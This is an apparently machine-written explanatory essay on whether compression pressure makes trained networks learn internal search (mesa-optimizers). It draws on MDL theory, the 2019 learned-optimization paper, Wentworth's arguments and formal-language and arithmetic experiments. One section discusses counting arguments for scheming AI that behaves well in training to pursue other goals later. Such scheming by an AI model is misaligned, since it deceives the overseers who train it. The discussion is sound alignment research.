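# The proves-too-much objection to compression arguments for learned search

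## The argument that compression favours learned search

A trained neural network that performs well at a complicated task might have learned many specific rules, or it might carry out a search, which means generating possible actions, scoring them against an objective, and outputting the best. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, expect search, and one of their main reasons is compression. They argue that training favours networks with short descriptions, and that a search procedure with a simple objective is a short way to encode complicated behaviour.

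According to the proves-too-much objection, the reasoning behind the compression argument would also establish conclusions that are plainly false. If training favoured short descriptions as strongly as the argument needs, trained networks should also contain exact algorithms, solvers for kinds of problem absent from training, and minimal goals. The networks that researchers have examined instead show a good deal of approximation and memorization. The dispute matters in practice because a network that searches has its own objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data.

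A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training usually means gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on a set of examples, shifts every weight slightly to lower the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Compression arguments try to predict it from the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

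### Description length

One string of a thousand binary digits alternates, 0101 and so on, and another records flips of a fair coin. The instruction "print '01' 500 times" produces the alternating string. The instruction has twenty characters, or 160 bits at eight bits a character. A million alternating digits would need an instruction only three characters longer.

The coin flips almost certainly have no such shortcut, so in practice the best description of them is the full list of results. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows this by counting. Fewer than 2^m descriptions are shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. The chance that some program saves more than twenty bits on a thousand flips is therefore below one in a million.

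The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that outputs it and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that changing the language shifts the complexity of any string by at most a constant, which depends only on the two languages. For short strings, this constant can still outweigh everything else. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string.

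The definition also leaves out running time, so two programs of the same length count the same however long each takes to run. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a forum post critical of the compression argument, gives the example of bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is extremely slow, but it may well be the shortest sorting program.

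The minimum description length principle (MDL) can handle real data, which mix pattern and accident. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives its simplest form, which is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given the hypothesis. Suppose a careless typist copies out the alternating string and gets ten digits wrong. The rule takes 160 bits, and each mistake adds about ten more, enough to pick out one place among a thousand. The total is roughly 260 bits, far below the thousand that a verbatim copy needs. MDL allows exceptions, but each one adds to the description length, and the winner is usually a fairly simple hypothesis with a good but imperfect fit.

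For neural networks, the first difficulty is defining L(H). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* starts from the lack of a principled, universal measure of complexity for such models. In this debate, the description length of a network means the number of bits needed to specify what it computes. The number of weights does not measure this, because a network with a billion weights may compute something that a ten-line program could also compute. Description-length pressure is any tendency of training to prefer, among networks that fit the data about equally well, those with shorter descriptions.

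### Lookup, heuristics and two senses of search

A policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input, such as a move to every chess position. A lookup policy stores the right output for each input separately. A heuristic, such as "bring your pieces towards the centre" in chess, is a rule that gives good answers on some range of inputs but is not correct on all of them.

"Search" is harder to define, and people in this debate have misunderstood each other because they use the word differently. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses it in the narrow sense, which means evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. The route-finding algorithm A*, which may examine millions of candidates before it answers, is a central example. A thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating, clearly does not search in this sense.

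The alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defends a broad sense of "search", in which it is any general procedure that takes a goal from a wide class and returns a plan for it. His example in *What's General-Purpose Search* is a person planning a trip to the grocery store, who finds a free slot in the calendar, picks the shop closest to where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later. The planner never draws up complete plans and compares them, so this is search in the broad sense but hardly at all in the narrow one. *Searching for Search*, a post from later that year, concedes that the meaning of the word is unclear outside the textbook examples.

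Learned search is search that a network carries out with its own trained weights. The qualification matters because programmers often add search from outside: the strongest systems for chess and Go at the end of the 2010s paired a trained network with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for outputs scoring well on an objective represented inside it. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta": the model sits one level below the training process, which is also an optimizer.)

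Whether something is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. This definition, with its space of candidates and explicit objective, reads most naturally in the narrow sense, although Wentworth holds that the arguments for mesa-optimization need the broad sense.

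### The argument of 2019

The compression argument takes up four paragraphs of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, under the heading "Compression of complex policies". In numbered form it runs:

1. In some tasks, good performance requires a very complex policy.
2. Training generally favours learned algorithms of lower complexity.
3. A search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it produces, because the network need only encode how to find the right output, and not every right output.
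4. So, all else being equal, training is drawn towards search.

The argument is most persuasive for chess. No lookup policy could cover every possible position, but a tree search guided by heuristics plays well across all of them, and its description stays the same length however many positions arise. The description can be shorter still if the search can work out at run time which features of its environment matter, because training then has less to build in. Hubinger and colleagues give a classifier trained on random noise as the opposite extreme. It gains nothing from compression because the noise, like the coin flips, has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

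They give several reasons for the claim that training favours low complexity. A network of limited size has to get as much performance as it can from its capacity. Designers often add explicit penalties or constraints, such as making different parts of a network share weights. The architecture itself may also have an implicit bias towards simplicity, for which they cite Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. That paper studies the map from settings of a network's weights to the functions the network computes. Many settings give the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, training that starts from a random setting is more likely to end at a simple function. Valle-Pérez and colleagues build on a mathematical result that describes the form this bias takes where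 it exists, but does not prove that a given map has it. They argue that the maps of neural networks meet the result's conditions.

More recent work supports a version of the same premise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as a learner that picks the model p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the cost of describing the model, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits per example that p wastes by comparison with the true distribution. When N is small the cost of the model dominates and a crude shortcut wins. As N grows, a complex but accurate model starts to pay for itself. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, to which they had added colours and watermarks as rival clues, trained networks moved from clue to clue along the path that the calculation predicts.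 So there is evidence of a preference for simplicity, but one that yields as data accumulate, and these experiments concern which clues a classifier relies on, not whether it searches. How strong the preference is in large networks on realistic tasks is a separate matter.

The weakest joint, to my eye at least as the argument is usually retold, is the step from compression to search.

The 2019 text calls a mesa-optimizer "an example" of a policy that exploits the general structure of a task. A compact set of heuristics is another example, and nothing in the four paragraphs shows that search is shorter than such a set. The text compares search with memorizing the correct output for each input, but almost any general rule would be shorter than that.

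Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a learned algorithm that must output a path through a maze, where training contains only one maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a turn-by-turn route has a high description length, while a general path-finding procedure has a fairly low one. As a rough example, if each fork offers two ways on, a route past 10,000 forks takes 10,000 bits, while a path-finding program of 300 characters takes 2,400. With only 100 forks, the stored route would be much shorter than the program. If the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough, they write, training might find a mesa-optimizer that solves all mazes, even though it was trained on only one. They offered this as a thought experiment and did not test it.

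The same paper contains a neighbouring argument that does not rest on description length. Suppose that an environment has N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy, and that training has a budget P of optimization, in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a network that can do x bits of searching at run time uses up f(x) of the budget, and the remainder has to cover all N situations. Each situation then gets

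(P − f(x))/N + x

bits of optimization. As N grows, the first term shrinks and x does not, so the best design shifts towards search at run time. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. It turns on the variety of the tasks, and an objection to compression leaves it standing.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" heavily qualifies the compression argument. It says that training favours compressed policies only "all else being equal". A model that learns each output independently, like a table, will never be a mesa-optimizer, while a hypothetical training process that looked for the shortest source code would be more likely to find one. For realistic training, the paper says it is "less clear" how far mesa-optimizers will prevail. A penalty on running time should work against search, because a heuristic worked out in advance gives its answer faster. Gradient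 descent might also be unable to reach a search procedure through small improvements. The paper also notes a difference from evolution, which is under extra pressure to compress the design of a brain because DNA can hold only limited information. Deep learning sets the weights directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

### Wentworth's version of 2022

In August 2022 Wentworth made a much stronger version of the argument in an online discussion about what an AI system would come to value if a person rewarded it for making them smile. The discussion opened with the guess that the system would learn "a spread of situationally-activated computations" that steer towards whatever had earned reward in the past, such as a tendency to tell a joke when someone is near. Wentworth replied that such a spread is a poor candidate because it is not compact.

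Wentworth's reasoning starts from parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's weights. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more are free to vary without changing it. A compact policy therefore fills more of the space, and training is more likely to find it. In a network of a hundred weights, each either on or off, 2^80 settings implement a policy that fixes twenty weights, while 2^50 implement one that fixes fifty, so the compact policy fills about a billion times as much of the space. Wentworth added that whatever training finds must also score nearly perfectly on the training data. He argued that an explicit search process with simple objectives meets both requirements and is much more compact than a collection of situation-specific computations, so we can "probably rule out" the latter.

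He developed the case a few days later in *What's General-Purpose Search*. He argued that compactness favours a few general pieces over many specialised ones, provided that the architecture is expressive enough and the environment varied enough. Search is also recursive. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same procedure can handle both if it accepts any pair of endpoints. A network that stores one reusable procedure needs less space than one that stores many. A general method can also generate the heuristics that make search efficient, so the network need not store a long list of them. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which can help in choosing a passage to try.

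Wentworth quoted *Risks from Learned Optimization* and presented this argument as the paper's, but several of his premises are stronger than those in the paper. Hubinger and colleagues claimed a general bias towards low complexity and questioned how much it would matter in realistic training. Wentworth's appeal to volume supplies a mechanism that should operate in any network with spare parameters. If the arithmetic above is a fair guide, the shorter policy's advantage also grows exponentially with the difference in length.

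The comparison between policies has changed even more. In 2019 search had to be shorter than memorization, whereas in 2022 it has to be shorter than a collection of heuristics. Such a collection is already a compressed policy, since "if someone is near, tell a joke" covers many situations in one line. A fair comparison would also count everything search needs to work, including some model of what actions lead to. johnswentworth gives reasons to expect search to be shorter overall but no measurement, and the original comment excludes the heuristics only "insofar as" they really are much less compact. He also extended the reasoning from procedures to goals, and expected a trained system's values to come from a small number of simple sources.

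The later version claims less in one respect. Search in the broad sense can include cached solutions to common subproblems and heuristics fitted to a particular environment, and a network with many of these starts to resemble the spread that Wentworth wanted to exclude.

Both versions are still in use. *Deep Learning for Physicists* says only that it "can be advantageous" for a model to plan instead of memorizing an output for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, lists compression among three pressures that make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems. It makes the same easy comparison with lookup tables as the 2019 argument, but the confidence of its conclusion is closer to Wentworth's.

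The force of the objection depends on that difference in confidence. If networks have only a mild tendency towards short descriptions, many of them could still never search. But a pressure strong enough to rule out a family of heuristic policies should also visibly affect everything else that networks learn.

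## How the objection is built

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also prove something known to be false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, the greatest being anyone can conceive, must exist, because a being that existed only in the mind would be less great than a real one. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same steps would prove the existence of a perfect island. If there is no such island, something in Anselm's argument is wrong. Gaunilo's reply does not identify the mistake, and philosophers still disagree about what it is. The reply also does not show that God does not exist, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

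The objection to compression arguments has both limitations. It can show that some premise or step fails without showing which, and trained networks might search even if compression gives no reason to expect it. No author seems to have set out the whole objection in one place, but its parts fit together like this:

1. If description-length pressure is strong enough to make trained networks search, it is also strong enough to give them exact algorithms, universal solvers and minimal goals.
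2. Trained networks do not, as a rule, have exact algorithms, universal solvers or minimal goals.
3. So description-length pressure is not strong enough to make trained networks search.

An exact algorithm is correct on every input of its task, including inputs far outside the training data. A universal solver handles any problem in a broad class, including kinds that never appeared in training. A minimal goal is the objective with the shortest description among those compatible with good training performance.

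A process that selects for short descriptions should favor universal rules, general problem solvers, and short goals. A universal rule needs no list of exceptions. A general solver needs no description of the kind of problem it will be given, and if running time isn't penalized, it can be as crude as bogosort. A short goal saves bits just as a short procedure does.

The argument is a modus tollens: if A then B; not B; so not A. That form is valid, so a defender of compression has to reject premise 1 or premise 2.

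### The premise of equal pressure

Premise 1 is easier to doubt than it looks. It treats the preference for short descriptions as a single force and assumes that all four outcomes need the same amount of it. Suppose that a short candidate saves B bits by comparison with its longer rival but has a disadvantage of size C, perhaps because it runs more slowly or because gradient descent cannot easily reach it. Let λ be the amount of disadvantage that training will accept to save one bit. The short candidate wins if

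λ · B > C,

so it needs a pressure λ greater than C/B. Both B and C can differ from one outcome to another. To take some invented figures, a search procedure that saves 1,000 bits over a set of heuristics, at a cost of 10, needs a pressure above 0.01. A universal solver that saves another 100 bits over that procedure, at a cost of 50, needs a pressure above 0.5. At any pressure between 0.01 and 0.5, training would produce search without universal solvers, and premise 1 would be false.

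The objection requires only one outcome that is clearly absent and takes no more pressure than search, so the two pressures need not be equal. If exact algorithms took less pressure than search, their absence would count even more strongly against search.

There are reasons to expect the requirements to differ. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope quote in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might serve another. Such a system also can't save resources by exploiting the structure of a particular task. Both problems affect a universal solver fully, and a search procedure fitted to one kind of task much less. But they also affect general-purpose search of the sort Wentworth describes, so a defender who uses them to explain the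 absence of universal solvers weakens the case for the search he expects.

Wentworth's appeal to volume also makes it harder to hold a universal solver and a search procedure to different standards. A policy's share of parameter space depends only on how many weights it leaves free, so freeing a given number of weights should increase the solver's share as much as the search procedure's. Wentworth could still answer that the solver is not shorter, or that it is too slow to score well in training, but he would then have to show that search does not have the same defects.

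Both sides also need a common way to measure length. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on whether AI systems will deceive the people training them, finds that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and how training selects for it. As Carlsmith describes it, Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Short code does not guarantee a small number of weights. A loop that repeats a step a thousand times takes one or two lines of code, but a network with fifty layers may be unable to run it in a single pass. A defender can use this difference to explain why networks lack some elegant algorithm. But textbook search algorithms are also short in code, and they may not be short in weights either.

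### A parody of the counting argument

Belrose and Pope's essay contains the clearest worked example of a proves-too-much objection in this area, although its target is a counting argument for scheming, not a compression argument. A scheming AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other ends later. Carlsmith's report sets out the counting argument. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, because good behaviour in training helps it achieve whatever goal it has. In that sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among high-scoring systems, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more compelling, one that gives the possibility of scheming substantial weight without relying on an exact count.

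Belrose and Pope apply the same form of argument to overfitting. A network that generalises, meaning it does well on examples absent from its training data, has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits does well on its training data and badly elsewhere, so it can do almost anything on new examples. There are "more" networks that overfit, so by this reasoning training will probably produce one, but networks usually generalise.

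Their illustration is an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^100,000,000 functions assign an answer to every problem. The training set contained 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 of the functions answer all of them correctly, a number with more than 430 million digits. One of these picked at random would answer about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems correctly. If training picked functions this way, no network would learn to add, yet networks trained on the task do generalise to new problems.

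Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues as evidence that networks can represent the bad functions, which otherwise should not be counted. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit the training data but failed on other examples, and these networks usually lay quite close in parameter space to the good ones that ordinary training finds. The counting argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, provided that the training settings are scaled to match the width.

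The trouble extends beyond addition. *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) states that, among all functions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, the vast majority of those that match the truth on a small sample do no better than chance outside it. With seven inputs there are 128 possible cases. If a sample covers 28 of them, 2^100 functions fit it perfectly, and nearly all of these get roughly half of the other hundred cases right. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* compares a polynomial with a network. One would expect a polynomial of degree 500,000 to generalise very poorly after fitting 50,000 points, but a network with 500,000 parameters generalises well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits.

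Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nothing favours one over another. They reject the principle altogether because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, if one divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half.

Hubinger drew a different lesson in the comments on the essay. He thought counting is sound, but that one should count algorithms, or settings of a network's weights, rather than functions.

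The addition example shows how much this changes. Suppose a network stores 20,000 bits. Each answer takes a little over 14 bits, so a table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,200 and leaves 5,800 free. If a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, it leaves 19,000 free. There are then 2^5,800 ways to store the table and 2^19,000 ways to store the program. The program can be stored in 2^13,200 times as many ways, even though the spare bits beside the table could produce arbitrary answers to other problems.

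Wentworth used this arithmetic to favour compact policies. Another participant in the discussion called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", which seems right when the count is over algorithms. *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* argues that the bias does not depend on the optimizer and arises because random construction samples some models more often than others. So the parody refutes an argument that gives every function equal weight, but not the claim that training favours short descriptions.

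Belrose and Pope's second parody, aimed directly at simplicity, is less convincing. They argue that overfitting is simpler than generalising, and that training should therefore favour it, because an overfitting network can compute something trivial, such as a constant, outside its training data. But a network that answers the 992 training problems correctly and outputs zero for all the others has to tell the 992 apart from the rest. It needs either the table or a program for addition plus a way of recognising the training problems, and both are longer than the program for addition alone.

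### Generalisation and memorization

Belrose and Pope's case against counting arguments is awkward to use against compression arguments because it relies on the fact that networks generalise. Defenders of compression take that fact as evidence for their premise that training prefers simple functions. A participant in the discussion reports Hubinger as saying that his arguments would be much weaker if networks did not generalise. The objection to compression arguments for learned search instead stresses that networks memorise. A critic who used both objections without qualification would contradict themselves by claiming that networks do not memorise when rejecting counting arguments and that they do when rejecting compression arguments.

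The two observations are compatible if the pressure has an intermediate strength. Generalisation concerns average performance on new examples, while memorisation concerns particular training examples, so one network can do both. MDL already allows for this, since the shortest description of the careless typist's string was a rule with ten exceptions. In the model above, generalisation sets a lower limit on λ, because the pressure, together with whatever else favours general rules, has to be strong enough for those rules to beat lookup tables. Memorisation can set an upper limit only if the network stored the examples when it could have represented a shorter rule instead. A list of random telephone numbers has no shorter rule, so we can't infer an upper limit from a network that stores one.

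Even a firm lower limit would not complete the case for search. A network that has learned to add is evidence that training can favour a general rule over a lookup table, but Wentworth's argument requires training to favour search over a collection of heuristics, and heuristics generalise too. The heuristic "if someone is near, tell a joke" works with people who never appeared in training. Evidence that networks generalise therefore supports a preference for short descriptions, but it does not show that the preference is strong enough to produce search.

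### Strict and graded versions

The objection has a strict form and a graded form. In the strict form, the compression argument is invalid and gives no reason to expect search. Belrose and Pope take this line against counting and simplicity arguments for scheming, saying that this form of reasoning leads to false conclusions and should be rejected. In the graded form, the argument has some force, but less than its defenders claim.

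The strict form of the objection is weak against the 2019 text, which claims only a bias towards compressed policies, all else being equal. Networks that approximate and memorize are compatible with such a bias, because other things are seldom equal. A critic would have to show that the bias does not exist or does not favour search, and the experiments of Marty and colleagues are evidence that some preference for simplicity exists. Wentworth's attempt to rule out a spread of heuristics is more vulnerable to the objection, because a preference that other considerations regularly outweigh cannot rule out much.

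The graded form can also work even if premise 1 is somewhat doubtful. Suppose that strong and weak pressure are initially equally likely. Strong pressure gives each of the four outcomes a 90% chance, and weak pressure gives each a 20% chance, independently of the others. These invented numbers put the initial chance of search at 55%. If exact algorithms, universal solvers and minimal goals all turn out to be absent, strong pressure becomes very unlikely, and the chance of search falls to about 20%.

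Now suppose those three outcomes are harder to produce than search, so even strong pressure gives each only a 40% chance. Their absence then lowers the chance of search to about 41%. If strong pressure made them no more likely than weak pressure does, their absence would leave the chance of search at 55%.

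## Exact algorithms and approximate heuristics

Exact algorithms are the easiest of the three predicted outcomes to test, because some tasks have a known solution that is short and perfect. A researcher can build that solution into a network by hand and check whether training keeps it. A researcher can also penalize every bit of the network's description, which ordinary training does not do. If exact algorithms survive with that penalty but not in ordinary training, then ordinary training puts too little pressure on description length to preserve them.

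The cleanest experiments use formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a strict rule. One of the simplest contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with equal numbers of a's and b's. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. During the a's it can only estimate the chance of another a, but once the first b appears, the number of a's determines the rest of the string, including where it ends. To predict the rest correctly for strings of every length, the network has to count the a's.

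### A hand-built counter

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built such a counter by hand in an LSTM, a common type of network that carries a small memory from one symbol to the next. The value in one memory cell goes up by one for every a and down by one for every b. The network predicts the end of the string when the value returns to zero, which works for any number of a's.

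They then trained LSTMs of the same size on the same task, in 3,360 configurations with different amounts of data, starting weights and safeguards against overfitting. The best network was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and handles every string with up to 72. At 73 it begins to accept strings that are one b short. The researchers found a counter in this network too, but it was leaky. The figure of 72 slightly overstates how far the network generalizes beyond its training, because the strings used to decide when to stop training and to choose the best network went up to 71.

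Lan, Chemla and Katzir blame the training objective, rather than gradient descent, for the failure to learn the exact counter. Training minimises the error on the examples, often with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). Both penalties are meant to keep networks simple, but a small weight can still hold a lot of information.

Their description-length code writes each weight as a fraction. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits and the sign takes one more, so 2/5 takes 5 + 7 + 1 = 13 bits. The weight 127, which the hand-built counter relies on, takes 19 bits, while 0.123, or 123/1000, takes 37. An L2 penalty reverses the order and is about a million times as large for 127 as for 0.123.

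The exact network and the best trained one have almost the same average error on the training data, so the penalty determines which has the lower loss. With a light L2 penalty, the lowest loss near the exact network was about 37,000, against 42 near the trained one. With description length as the penalty, the exact network had the lower loss, about 3,900 against 5,900. A network trained without a penalty or any other safeguard against overfitting reached a slightly lower error than the exact network, because no finite sample has exactly the right proportions of long and short strings, and a trained network can fit these chance deviations.

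The comparison can rule out objectives more easily than it can support MDL. The researchers examined a grid of 2,601 settings around each network, along two random directions. A single neighbour with a lower loss shows that the exact counter is not an optimum of that loss. As the researchers acknowledge, however, finding no such neighbour on the grid does not prove that the counter is the optimum under MDL. With the lightest L1 penalty, moreover, the lowest-loss neighbour of the exact network still had perfect test accuracy.

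### Six languages and four objectives

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to six languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Two require counting letters. Dyck-1 consists of well-matched parentheses, for which a counter is also enough. Dyck-2 adds square brackets, and a counter cannot detect that "([)]" is wrong, so the network needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. The remaining two are nested sums of ones, such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs chase dogs".

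For each language, the researchers put one copy of a network that solves it perfectly into a large population of random networks. A genetic algorithm then made random changes to weights and wiring and tended to keep the networks with better scores. The score was the training error plus one of three penalties (description length, L1 or L2), or the error alone with a generous cap on network size. Description length covered the number of units, each unit's function, the connections and the weights. Gradient descent cannot minimise description length directly, because the length jumps when a weight changes slightly, for example from 1/2 to 501/1000.

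The table gives the lengths of the exact network and the network the search ended with under MDL, and the test gap under each objective. The gap is the percentage by which a network's error on the test set exceeds the theoretical minimum. The test set contains all strings up to some length, each weighted by how often it should occur.

| Language | Exact network (bits) | MDL result (bits) | Gap: MDL | Gap: L1 | Gap: L2 | Gap: no penalty |
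|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a^n b^n c^n | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English fragment | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

On Dyck-1, MDL produced a network as short as the exact one, while the L1 penalty produced a network of 753 bits and the L2 penalty one of 1,140 bits. The networks trained with the three rival objectives all fitted the training strings more closely than the exact network does, but did worse on the test.

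A small gap does not show that a network is exact, however, because long strings hardly affect the gap. In a^n b^n, fewer than one string in a hundred billion has 73 or more a's, so a network that failed on those strings, as the trained LSTM did, would show no visible gap. In both Dyck languages, the test strings have at most ten symbols. The gap can be negative because the test set leaves out the longest strings.

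MDL's advantage also shrinks when the wiring is frozen and only the weights can change. The gaps on Dyck-1 were then 0.1% under MDL, 1.1% under L1 and 1.2% under L2, and on a^n b^n all four objectives stayed within 0.2%. Much of the gap in the main experiment therefore came from networks growing new parts, which ordinary training cannot do. The objectives still differed on the harder languages. On the English fragment, the gap was 0.8% under MDL and 39.3% under L2.

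Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from exact weights on the three languages for which they had suitable networks, and it drifted away from those weights every time. On Dyck-1, the gap rose from 0.8% at the start to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The code for the weights grew much more, from 148 bits to roughly 4,900. But a weight that moves from 1/2 to 0.501 goes from 9 bits to 41 while the network behaves almost as before, so the description length of what the network computes may have changed very little.

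Gradient descent without a penalty therefore moved away from the exact solution, but not far. These runs could not include an MDL penalty, so they do not show whether gradient descent with a smooth substitute for MDL would stay at the exact solution.

### Exact networks from scratch

Finding an exact network is harder than keeping one. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had already run a genetic search under MDL that started from random networks with no internal units. For a^n b^n, it found a network with a single internal unit, whose value rises by one on each a and falls by one on each b. The network is small enough that the researchers could trace every unit's value and prove that its predictions are right, to within a tiny margin, for every string in the language.

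They proved a stronger result for binary addition, that the network correctly adds numbers of any length. It learned from 400 pairs of small numbers, fed in digit by digit from the right. One unit adds the two current digits to the carry from the previous step. A second unit halves this total and rounds down to get the next carry. The output is the total minus twice the new carry. For example, if both digits and the carry are 1, the total is 3, the new carry is 1 and the output digit is 1. This is ordinary column addition in base two. The best conventional recurrent network got 79.4% of the test answers right.

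A defender of compression could reply to the LSTM experiment that Wentworth's pressure comes from spare parameters, and an LSTM with three memory cells has only about a hundred weights. But Lan, Geyer and colleagues also trained conventional networks with up to 128 memory units, which have tens of thousands of weights, and none of their conventional networks solved any of the tasks perfectly. On a^n b^n the best one predicted 99.8% of the determined symbols, but a network that always predicted another b, and never the end of the string, would score about the same on test strings of that length.

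The genetic search also fell short in places. It reached 99.9% rather than 100% on the four-letter language a^n b^n c^n d^n. On Dyck-2, it did not find a stack even with 20,000 training strings, although the researchers had built one by hand and knew that it scored better. They suggest that a stack may work only when complete, so a partial one would not improve a network's score.

The choice of code also helps exact solutions. In this code, a unit that rounds down takes only four extra bits, so an adder that depends on rounding is very short. A network without such a unit would need more bits to do the same thing, and when networks are only a few hundred bits long, that difference can decide the outcome. The experiments therefore show that description-length pressure can produce exact algorithms when the available parts suit the task, but not that it must.

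### When the shorter description is inexact

In the Dyck-2 run, the MDL search started with the exact stack network, which takes 579 bits, and replaced it with a 327-bit network that has a 2.0% test gap. This was the right choice by the standard of MDL, because the shorter network saved 252 bits and needed only about 9 more bits to describe the 500 training strings. The search with frozen wiring found a 490-bit exact network that fits just as well as the original, but its total is still about 150 bits more than the inexact network's.

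More data would change the result. The inexact network wastes about 0.0175 bits per training string. At that rate, an exact network of 490 bits would match its total bits after roughly 9,000 strings, and the original exact network would do so after roughly 14,000. This is consistent with the earlier experiment with 20,000 strings, where the exact stack had a total of 147,804 bits and the best network the search found had 148,497. The agreement is only rough because the approximations in the two experiments were different networks.

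The English fragment is another case, besides Dyck-2. The 414-bit network preferred under MDL gives zero probability to at least one symbol that can come next.

If a learner that explicitly minimises description length can settle on an approximation, finding one in a trained network does not by itself show that training has little or no preference for short descriptions. A critic also has to show that the exact rule was short enough, and the examples numerous enough, for it to minimise total description length. For counting letters and matching one kind of bracket, both conditions hold with a few hundred strings, and conventional training still misses the exact solution. The first prediction fails most clearly on these tasks, whereas its failure on Dyck-2 with 500 strings would have shown very little.

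### Addition in language models

An exact method for addition seems worthwhile for a language model too, because a handful of units can implement it and internet text is full of sums. Researchers have looked inside several models to find out what methods they use instead.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the openly available models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3. They replaced internal activations with those from a different problem and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to explain most of the performance on each operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and another could respond because the first number is even. Each slightly raises the scores of some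 answers, and together they give 158 the highest score.

The researchers assigned 91% of the most important neurons to such types. Disabling one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, so other neurons could often make up for the loss. Earlier versions of Pythia are public, and the same kind of mechanism already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance of the earliest one that was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and distinguished it from both a robust algorithm and memorized answers. Taken alone, their result is good evidence for the objection.

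In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) interpreted two of the same models differently. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B represent a number by its position along a line and on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 2πa/T, so adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, the angle of 5, and 5 is the last digit of 95. Earlier work had found the same method in small networks trained only on modular addition.

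To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with one number changed, then restored the model's representation of the original number. Restoring only the fitted line and circles raised the score of the right answer about 86% as much as restoring the whole representation. GPT-J's later layers combine the two numbers into a representation of the sum and then read the answer from it.

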